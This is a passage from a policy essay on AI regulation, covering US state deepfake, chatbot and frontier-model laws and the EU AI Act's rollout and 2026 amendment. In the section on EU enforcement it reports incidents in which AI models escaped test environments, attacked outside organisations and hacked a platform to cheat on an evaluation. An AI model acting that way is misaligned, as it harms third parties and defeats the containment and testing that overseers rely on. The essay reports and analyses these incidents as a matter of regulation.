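|---|---|---|
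| Deepfakes | 301 bills by the summer, 67 laws in the full year (MultiState) | 188 bills by March (Free State Foundation) |
| Chatbots and children | 72 child safety bills (University of Florida), 2 laws on companion chatbots (Brennen) | More than 100 chatbot bills, 14 laws (Brennen) |
| Hiring and discrimination | Dozens of broad bills, no laws (Brennen and colleagues) | Colorado narrowed its law (Brennen) |
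| Government use | 64 bills and 13 laws by the summer (MultiState) | No figure |
| Catastrophic risk | 2 laws, in California and New York (Brennen) | 1 bill passed, in Illinois (Brennen) |

Deepfake bills also pass more often than the rest. By the summer of 2025, fewer than 11 per cent of 1,080 AI bills had become law, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025), but 68 of the 301 deepfake bills had, or 23 per cent. That leaves at most about 50 laws from the other 779 bills, or 6 per cent. (MultiState's later totals for deepfakes are slightly lower, presumably because it reclassified a few laws.)

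MultiState calls deepfakes "an easy target for state lawmakers". This seems to be because deepfake laws usually punish the people who make or share the fakes, who have no lobbyists, while discrimination laws put duties on employers, landlords and software companies, which do. Deepfake laws also need no new agency, because existing police and courts can enforce them. Brennen and colleagues add that the Trump administration's hostility to diversity programmes made discrimination a harder subject for state legislators.

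Of the 136 laws that MultiState had counted by November 2025, 110 put no duties on private companies that build or use AI. Besides the deepfake laws, 19 covered only government bodies and 26 contained no mandates. Utah extended a law that, among other things, makes clear that fraud committed with AI is still fraud. Some of the 26 set up committees to study AI, which is about the easiest action a legislature can take. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found such committees in 31 states, 18 of which had published a report. The reports emphasized benefits and treated risks briefly. But the researchers also cite evidence that states with a committee were more likely to pass consumer protection laws on AI, so a study can be a first step toward regulation.

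### The turn to chatbots

In 2026 state legislators were most active on companion chatbots, programs that people talk to as friends or partners. Brennen and colleagues had predicted that, with elections coming, legislators might introduce "marquee messaging bills" on child safety, meant more for campaign speeches than for enactment. Legislators introduced more than 100 chatbot bills, but 14 became law, a higher rate than for AI bills overall in 2025. Democrats controlled the government in six of the states that passed them and Republicans in eight.

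Most of these laws build on those that California and New York passed in 2025. Operators must warn users that they are talking to a machine and must deal with risks such as self-harm. Oregon's law, like California's, also lets individuals sue. Tennessee went much further, making it a serious felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support and letting people sue for $150,000 in damages, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine lobbies for startups and dislikes most of these laws. In the same session, Tennessee commissioned a study of how to regulate chatbots. Legislators set the penalties before the study, so they seem to have been in a hurry to act. Still, a felony charge and a private right to sue are more than symbolic.

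The number of AI bills a state considers is a poor guide to how many it passes. Across the five most common subjects of AI bills in 2025, New York considered 76 bills and passed few, while Texas considered 41 and passed more than a quarter, according to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*. A New York legislator can therefore take a position on AI by sponsoring a bill that is unlikely to become law.

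### From three states to nearly all

California, Texas and Virginia passed the first deepfake laws in 2019. Virginia extended its ban on sharing intimate pictures without consent to cover fakes. Texas banned deceptive videos meant to hurt a candidate in the 30 days before an election. California passed a law on each subject. Ugwuoke and Sanfilippo (2025), in *The Current Landscape of Deepfake Legislation in the United States*, counted 319 state deepfake bills from 2019 to 2024, with a surge in 2024, and found the states' approach fragmented.

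Sexual deepfakes were the larger problem from the start. The company Deeptrace reported in 2019 that 96 per cent of the deepfake videos it found online were pornography made without the subject's consent. Laws followed slowly. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*, a running tracker, listed 32 states with laws on sexual deepfakes in January 2025, 45 that July and 46 in January 2026. Some of these laws cover images of children and others cover images of adults, and only 18 states had laws addressing both. Older laws may fill some of the gaps. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) also finds large differences in penalties and in whether victims can sue.

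Nobody seems to publish a national count of prosecutions, which makes it hard to judge whether the laws work. In December 2023, police in Florida arrested two boys aged 13 and 14 for making fake nude pictures of classmates, under a state law passed the year before. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudify" websites under older laws against unfair business practices. Deepfake laws have an advantage over New York City's hiring law because a victim usually finds out about the image and can go to the police, although finding out who made it is harder.

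The laws on sexual images have also had stronger constitutional support. Before most states had considered deepfakes, the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota upheld laws against sharing real intimate pictures without consent. A fake picture reveals no private fact, so it raises a slightly different question, but the injury to the person shown is much the same.

### Election deepfakes in court

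Laws on election deepfakes are fewer and face much more legal trouble. Ballotpedia counted 28 states with such a law in January 2026, and MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* counted 31 that July. Most of the laws allow a deepfake if it carries a disclaimer, and most of those with a time limit apply in the 90 days before an election. Maryland, Minnesota, Oregon and Texas ban deceptive deepfakes even with a disclaimer. Colorado requires the file's metadata to name the tool that made it. The laws are broadly similar, but a campaign that runs one advertisement in several states has to check each state's law.

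The leading case began in 2024, when Christopher Kohls made a parody video with an AI-generated imitation of the voice of Kamala Harris, then running for president. Elon Musk reposted it on X, and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that such manipulation "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. On 17 September Newsom signed two bills. AB 2839 banned certain deceptive election content for 120 days before an election and in some cases for 60 days after it. AB 2655 required large platforms to block or label such content. Kohls sued the same day.

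Two weeks later a federal judge, John Mendez, called AB 2839 "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and blocked nearly all of it, leaving only a part on audio in place. The state had argued that the law punished knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm and that it protected parody, according to the order in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024). But the law exempted parody only if it carried a disclaimer in a prescribed format, and the required lettering would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

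In August 2025 he issued final rulings on both laws. He barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble because federal law protects platforms from liability for what their users post. He did not decide the free speech question for that law. He then struck down AB 2839 under the First Amendment. California appealed in September 2025, and the two sides filed their briefs in January and March 2026, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by HLLI, the group that represents Kohls.

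A federal court also blocked Hawaii's law, in January 2026, over its effect on parody and satire (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). In September a judge found Montana's law likely unconstitutional, although the law only required disclaimers on negative political advertisements with AI content (MediaPost, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*, 2026). The Montana case is a rare instance of someone using such a law. The political action committee accused of breaking it won (Hansen, *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*).

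These laws are weak mainly because courts blocked them, and a blocked law isn't necessarily symbolic. It's less clear whether legislators could foresee the rulings. The number of states with an election deepfake law rose from 21 to 28 between January and July 2025, after the first California ruling. Legislators who copied a blanket ban then were taking a position, since they had reason to think the law would fail. Those who required disclaimers instead could reasonably hope their laws would survive in court, at least until the Montana ruling.

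### Did election deepfakes matter?

In the best-known American case, thousands of New Hampshire voters got phone calls in January 2024 in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary, which Biden won. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. State prosecutors charged him under older laws on voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

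*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, examined 78 uses of AI in elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the major elections of 2024. Neither count covers what people send each other privately, and a small effect could decide a close election. The tools have also improved a lot since 2024. Still, there is little sign that deepfakes changed a result that year, and legislators kept passing laws against them.

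One reason may be that politicians are the people most likely to appear in an election deepfake. Legislators could picture themselves in the video, so they didn't need a disaster to make the harm vivid. This is an inference, but it would explain why so many states took the unusual step of acting on a harm that had barely occurred.

### Forty-eight hours

Congress has passed one major law on AI-generated content, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. It also requires platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid notice, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces (Biometric Update, *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*, 2025). State laws on the subject remain in force (WashU Law, *Explicit Images*).

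The Act does fairly well on the questions that the earlier cases failed. The duty is specific, and victims can see whether the image is still up. The penalties, up to about $53,000 per violation, are large enough to notice. Platforms had a year to prepare, and Congress kept the May 2026 deadline.

The penalties may also push platforms to remove lawful material. If a platform thinks a notice has a 5 per cent chance of being justified, and that the Commission would punish one failure in a hundred, leaving the image up has an expected cost of 5% × 1% × $53,000, or $26.50. That is far more than almost any single post earns. Deleting the image costs the platform next to nothing, because the Act shields platforms that remove material in good faith. Civil liberties groups therefore expect people to use false notices to get lawful material taken down, including criticism of themselves.

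In April 2026 a man from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty in what prosecutors described as the first conviction under the Act. The takedown duty has applied for only about half a year, too little time to say much about how the Commission uses it. The largest scandal came before the duty took effect. Around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real women on X, and some of children. The duty would have helped victims remove those pictures one at a time, but it puts no obligation on the company whose tool makes them. Some states are starting to hold more companies responsible. California's AB 621 extends liability to companies that keep providing services to a deepfake pornography site after someone has told them about it.

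The law may have had an earlier effect. MrDeepfakes, the largest website for such videos, closed in May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the bill by 409 votes to 2. The site blamed the loss of a service provider, and nobody has shown that the bill was the reason. Measuring the law's effect properly would require research like the studies of breach notification, comparing complaints or takedown times from before and after May 2026. Platforms hold most of that data.

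### Montana's right to compute

Legislators can also win attention by promising not to regulate. Montana's Right to Compute Act, Senate Bill 212, became law in April 2025, and its supporters called it the first of its kind in the country. It lets government restrict the private use of computing resources for lawful purposes only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Engine reports that similar measures have followed elsewhere.

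The Act offers less protection than it appears to. One legislature can't bind the next, so a later Montana statute regulating AI would override it. The Act can restrain agencies and city councils, but few of them were trying to limit computing. Courts already require about the same justification for many restrictions under free speech law, as the election deepfake cases show. Montana adopted its election deepfake law in the same year, so its legislators evidently saw no conflict between the two laws. On Newig's scales, the Act's expected effect looks low and its political benefit fairly high, though it may reassure a company choosing where to build a data centre.

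The Act's one real duty, which got less publicity than the right, is that anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure must write a risk management policy. That is presumably why *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) includes the Act in a survey of rules that companies have to follow. No agency appears to be responsible for checking the policies.

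### Do familiar harms crowd out catastrophic ones?

Only two of the state AI laws of 2025 dealt mainly with catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, and both rely largely on transparency requirements. This might suggest that deepfakes and chatbots took attention that larger dangers needed. Critics of talk about extinction have long made the opposite complaint, that it distracts people from harms already happening.

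Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' complaint in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms (such as discrimination and misinformation), or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Every group worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

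The experiments are good evidence about public opinion, because the samples were large and the researchers fixed their analysis in advance. The findings are harder to apply to a legislature. A survey respondent can worry about two risks at once, but a committee chair who spends an afternoon on chatbots can't spend it on frontier models. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people had read a few headlines, while legislators hear from lobbyists and voters for months. And they tested whether catastrophic risks distract people from familiar harms, while the pattern of state laws more strongly raises the possibility that familiar harms distract from catastrophic risks.

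State records don't show much crowding out either. California and New York, the first two states to regulate frontier models, also passed the first laws on companion chatbots, in the same year. Most deepfake bills are short and meet little opposition, so they probably take up little legislative time. A simpler disadvantage for catastrophic risk bills is that politicians get little credit for prevention. A legislator who wants to be seen acting on AI can choose a deepfake bill, and might have done nothing without that option.

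Pressure from Washington may matter more than competition for attention. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but said the federal government should leave some alone, including child safety laws. Brennen found that by July 2026 states had shifted towards child safety, data centres and consumer protection, and 29 states had passed an AI law, down from 39 at the same point in 2025. He thinks child safety and data centres would have drawn attention without the order. Still, a state senator choosing a subject that spring knew that a frontier AI bill might bring a federal lawsuit, while a chatbot bill was unlikely to.

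## The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers hiring software, chatbots, medical devices and the most capable general-purpose models in a single law, whereas American states have mostly legislated on AI one subject at a time. The strictest rules for everyday uses such as hiring and lending were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier delayed them to December 2027. The rules for general-purpose models, which were not in the original proposal, started on time.

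### The first-ever framework

On its web page *AI Act*, the European Commission calls the law "the first-ever legal framework on AI" and says it positions Europe to play a leading role globally. A few lines later, the Commission calls it the first "comprehensive" framework, which is easier to defend because China's rules on synthetic media came more than a year before the EU law. Smuha had already noted how much governments can achieve through definitions.

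Officials made the same claim before the law had a final text. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, reached a deal late on 8 December 2023 after three days of talks. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, wrote on social media that the EU was the "very first continent to set clear rules" for AI. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called it a historic moment. The Council announced that the law could set a global standard, as the GDPR had done. Officials then spent weeks turning the deal into a full legal text.

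The EU had this ambition before the deal. When the Commission proposed the law in April 2021, its vice-president Margrethe Vestager said the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms". One of the law's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, repeats the aim of making the EU a global leader in trustworthy AI. All this shows that officials wanted credit for going first, but they may also have had other aims, since the Brussels effect also rewards enforcement.

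### Four tiers of risk

The Act sorts uses of AI by the danger they pose. A spam filter is in the lowest tier and carries no duties. Chatbot providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled. Software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan is high-risk. Its maker must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work.

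The Act regulates high-risk AI systems in much the same way that European law regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. The manufacturer checks a product against the legal requirements, attaches the CE mark and can then sell it anywhere in the EU. National inspectors look for products on the market that don't meet the requirements. For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, the manufacturer does the check itself, and only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor.

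For job applicants, the Act's design improves on New York City's hiring law in two ways. First, it puts most of the duties on the software company, which has the data, and not just on the employer that rents the program. Second, a company that decides its CV software isn't high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow clerical task, must write down its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. New York doesn't require an employer that makes the same decision to record or report it.

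These are all familiar harms, and the 2021 proposal had no provisions specifically for general models whose makers could not say what people would use them for.

### General models after ChatGPT

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made that gap hard to ignore. Governments in the Council had already begun discussing general-purpose AI, but ChatGPT made the subject urgent. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service, lists the chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that the Parliament and the Council made to the Commission's text.

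The chapter requires every maker of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. As a rough guide, 10,000 chips that each perform a thousand trillion operations a second would reach that total in under twelve days. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI among its examples of systemic risks.

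This part of the Act is the best evidence against the view that the whole law is a gesture. AI had not yet caused a catastrophe, and laws passed without one were expected to be rare and to require only transparency. The negotiators also kept the duties despite strong opposition. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy, the EU's three largest economies, asked for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models, and the French start-up Mistral lobbied against the rules as well. Days after the deal, President Emmanuel Macron was still complaining that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced.

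However, the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks without saying how much risk may remain. A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail but largely lets each company set and explain its own limits. American regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act got stuck on the same question of how much risk is acceptable. Under the AI Act, the company decides first and the regulator can object.

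### Late standards and missing authorities

A rule that software must be "appropriately" accurate means little until somebody specifies how to measure accuracy. In European product law, private standards bodies do this by writing technical standards. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply with the law. Without such a standard, the company must still meet the requirement, but it has to work out for itself what would satisfy an inspector.

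In May 2023, the Commission asked the two main European standards bodies to write standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that deadline, and then missed the August deadline the Commission gave them in June 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to the Parliament's research service. The Commission had not asked for standards on general-purpose models.

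The Commission requested the standards seven months before negotiators agreed on the law, so the committees started work while its text was still changing. Standards for AI were also harder to write than standards for lifts. An engineer can say how much weight a cable must hold, but how much more often a hiring program may reject women than men is a political question, and the EU had handed it to technical committees. Kaminski's warning about harms that are hard to quantify applies here.

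Most national governments were late as well. Each had to choose the authorities that would enforce most of the Act and notify the Commission of a single contact point by 2 August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai that cites a European Parliament briefing.

| Step | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
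| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | On time |
| Standards for high-risk AI | April 2025, then August 2025 | One published by October 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | On time |
| National contact points | August 2025 | Eight of 27 by March 2026 |
| Commission's power to fine makers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | On time |
| Duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | Moved to December 2027 |
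| Schemes in each country for trying out AI under supervision | August 2026 | Moved to August 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2027 | Moved to August 2028 |

The Act's deadlines held when a ban, duty or power could take effect without much help from others, and slipped when they depended on 27 governments or on standards committees.

Even the deadlines that were kept could mean less than they seemed to. Makers of general-purpose models had duties from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them for another year. In the meantime, it planned to rely on warnings from a panel of independent scientists, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*. It did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into that year, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets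 independent expert support* (2026).

### The amendment of 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates. It is dated 8 July 2026, and its footnotes put the Parliament's vote on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the official record of the vote, also gives 16 June. The Parliament's research service says that lawmakers adopted the regulation on 29 May, which appears to be a mistake. The EU published the regulation on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

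There is a good case for calling the Commission's November 2025 proposal for a delay a retreat. In July, the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier answered that there would be no pause and no grace period. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, also opposed a delay, according to MLex's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*.

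The delay, presented as simplification, also has a lasting effect. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin can stay there without complying, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Selling one copy before that date is enough to cover later copies of the same model. Suppose a company starts selling CV-screening software in November 2027. Under the old dates it would have had to meet the requirements first, but now it can sell the same version for years without meeting them. Software that is updated often, as most is, will lose this exemption sooner, though the regulation leaves room to argue about which changes are significant.

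Some duties became weaker. Industrial machinery moved out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the separate law on machines by August 2028. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently. They must now take measures to "support the development" of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

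The first reason to call the amendment a repair is that standards were missing. The regulation's recitals attribute higher-than-expected costs to late standards and late national authorities, and a company that had to prove compliance to an authority that didn't exist would have had reason to complain. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, companies should not mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when standards were ready, with a latest possible date, but lawmakers set fixed dates in the final text. The Commission had also proposed dropping the database entry for makers that exempt themselves, but lawmakers kept a shorter version.

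The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, the sale of AI systems meant to produce child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers a general image tool if such pictures are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the maker has not taken reasonable measures to prevent them. It therefore applies to the company behind a tool like Grok, unlike America's Take It Down Act. The Commission's proposal in November 2025 had no such ban, and the Grok scandal followed within weeks. Lawmakers agreed on a rule against this vivid, familiar harm in about half a year, and in the same document they gave makers of hiring software another sixteen months to comply.

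Both readings are partly right, but the repair argument overlooks that the Act already let the Commission write its own "common specifications" if the standards bodies failed to deliver. The Commission had not done so by the summer of 2026, and the recitals list the delay in common specifications among the reasons for postponing the duties. The lack of authorities also helped to justify the postponement, and the Council, which approved it, is made up of the governments that were late in naming those authorities. Nobody who caused the problem faced consequences for it, and the amended AI Act has nothing like the 1990 Clean Air Act rule that gave industry a reason to avoid delay as well.

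Lobbying and an unrealistic timetable explain the postponement better than a wish to take credit for regulation that does nothing. Lawmakers who only wanted to be seen regulating would have had little reason to keep an unpopular register or to strengthen the regulator. The EU has also kept the high-risk duties in law, whereas Colorado abolished its impact assessments. A second postponement in 2027 would change this judgement, especially if the standards were ready by then.

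### Thirty-six people and two incidents

The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has had its full powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, request access to models and test them. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can also restrict a model's sale in the EU. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

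The Office is small for this job. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The two counts may cover slightly different groups, or some people may have left, but in both cases a few dozen specialists supervise all the world's leading developers. The amendment increased their work by giving the Office sole charge of many AI products built on a company's own general model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms. It also says that the Commission "should allocate adequate" staff and money, but this is in a recital that does not bind anyone or change the budget procedure.

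The arrangement still avoids the GDPR's reliance on Ireland, because the Commission enforces these rules itself. Unlike an appeal against an Irish fine, an appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a Commission decision.

The first test came almost at once, in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Anthropic said that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post. Makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, but the Office could not yet punish them for failing to.

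The AI Office used its new powers quickly. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. In September the spokesman Regnier said the Act was now "fully enforced" and raised the possibility of recalling models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The threat of a recall was new, but the Act was not yet fully enforced, because its duties for high-risk systems would not apply for more than a year.

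OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Office asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission also wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

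It is unclear whether the law covers what happened. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the cases as a test of whether the Act reaches models that escape during testing. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and several lawyers think this protects both companies. But the Act also requires makers of the most powerful models to reduce risks from a model's "development" as well as its use, which supports the Commission. The exemption is also harder to claim for Sol, OpenAI's flagship and one of its two models involved, if customers could already buy it. A court may have to decide. If the companies win, the part of the law that deals with catastrophic harm will have a large gap, and the EU's response will be good evidence of how seriously it takes that part.

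The Office also depends heavily on what companies tell it. In November several advocacy groups, two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about matters such as computing power and test results. The Office has opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, who may be its best source, since a few dozen officials in Brussels can't directly observe work in a California laboratory. Even so, it has moved much faster than the Irish data authority typically does. The companies it has questioned over the incidents are large and foreign, as one would expect from the Brussels effect. It has not yet fined anyone or publicly ordered a change to a model.

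### Did others copy it?

Several governments have borrowed from the Act. Brazil's Senate passed a bill with risk tiers in December 2024, and Vietnam passed a law with tiers a year later. Colorado's AI Act used the EU's terms "high-risk" and "deployer". Canada proposed a law on "high-impact" AI in 2022, after the European proposal was public, but the bill died in January 2025. Other governments have not followed the EU's approach. Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no fines, Britain has not passed a general AI law, and the Trump administration has opposed the European approach.

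South Korea has come closest to following the EU. Its AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending, labels on AI-generated content, and safety measures for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The government presented it as the first comprehensive AI law to take full effect, which it could do only because the EU was applying its own law in stages. Korean legislators had been working on AI bills for years before the EU reached its deal, so the European law probably influenced the terms and categories more than the decision to legislate. The duties resemble the EU's on paper, but the highest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a trivial amount for a large company, and the government has said it will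 not impose any fines for at least a year. This grace period could be a sensible way to teach companies the new law, or a way to have the law without the conflict of enforcing it. Only enforcement from 2027 onwards can show which.

None of these governments could have learned from the Act's results. The EU has postponed the high-risk tier and never applied it, though this is the part that others borrowed most readily. Colorado repealed its version before it took effect. Fewer governments have copied the chapter on general-purpose models, which the EU has started to enforce.

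The Commission no longer seems to rely only on other countries copying its rules. After the American elections of November 2026, it renewed its push for a global agreement on AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, and Virkkunen said she was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Countries that want to see how the high-risk rules work before copying them will have to wait until at least 2028.

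## State laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law about disasters that AI has not yet caused. The EU put its rules for the most capable models inside a large law that is mostly about other things. The three states wrote separate statutes on catastrophic harm, so the votes can't be explained by the popularity of other provisions. The laws are evidence that politicians don't act only on harms voters have already seen. But all three require much less of companies than the earlier California bill that led to them, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

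### Who asked for them

That bill, SB 1047, came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco (not the scholar of the same name who wrote about neglected catastrophes). Early demand for the bill came from specialists. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) opened with a letter in which current and former employees of AI companies warned of dangers including human extinction. The state Senate had already passed the bill 32 to 1.

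The advocacy groups Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored its successor, SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists a much broader range of supporters, including AI safety organisations, Anthropic, the state's labour federation and groups such as Mothers Against Media Addiction, which usually focus on familiar harms. In Illinois, Representative Daniel Didech tried to address both catastrophic and familiar harms in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which covered frontier models and children's use of chatbots. The law that Illinois eventually passed covers only frontier models. It passed the House by 110 votes to 0, so it did not need child-safety provisions to win support.

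The credit went mainly to governors and sponsors, and each state claimed to be first at something. California's law was the first to regulate catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) calls New York's the nation's first "comprehensive" regime for frontier developers, although California's governor had signed SB 53 less than three months earlier. Illinois, the third state, could be first only by adding a new requirement, and it chose yearly outside audits. According to MeriTalk, the governor's office called the result the strongest AI accountability framework in the country. The competition for credit therefore raised the requirements a little, as the contest between Nixon and Muskie had done on a far larger scale.

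Taking this position also drew political opposition. By the end of 2025, Wiener and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored his state's bill, were both running for Congress, and Leading the Future, a campaign fund backed by technology investors, had named Bores as its first target.

### From liability to disclosure

All four texts use the same computing threshold, 10^26 operations, but their requirements above it differ greatly. The table shows SB 1047 as the legislature sent it to the governor and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) as amended in 2026.

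| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Safety Measures Act (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed, September 2024 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 | In force from January 2027, main duties from 2028 |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
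| Threshold | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | 10^26 operations, with the main duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California's SB 53 | As in California's SB 53 |
| Ability to shut down | Required | None | None | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
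| Highest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of training compute, then 30 per cent, plus damages | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Enforcer | Attorney general, with a new Board of Frontier Models approving the rules | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general |

California's *SB 1047* would have required a developer, before training a model, to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol that included tests, and be able to stop the training and every copy under its control. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from events such as cyberattacks on infrastructure, and record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not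 have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. If a developer broke these rules and people died, the attorney general could have sued for damages, and the court would have considered whether the developer's precautions were worse than those of comparable companies.

SB 53 has no such duty of care. The idea appears only in the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), where the California Legislature writes that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care". Colorado made the same change in 2026, when it dropped a duty of reasonable care to protect people from discrimination and kept the notices. The duty of care disappeared for both a familiar harm and a catastrophic one, which suggests that companies resist this kind of liability whatever the harm is. SB 53's official name, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, describes the law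 accurately, and its findings don't promise more than that.

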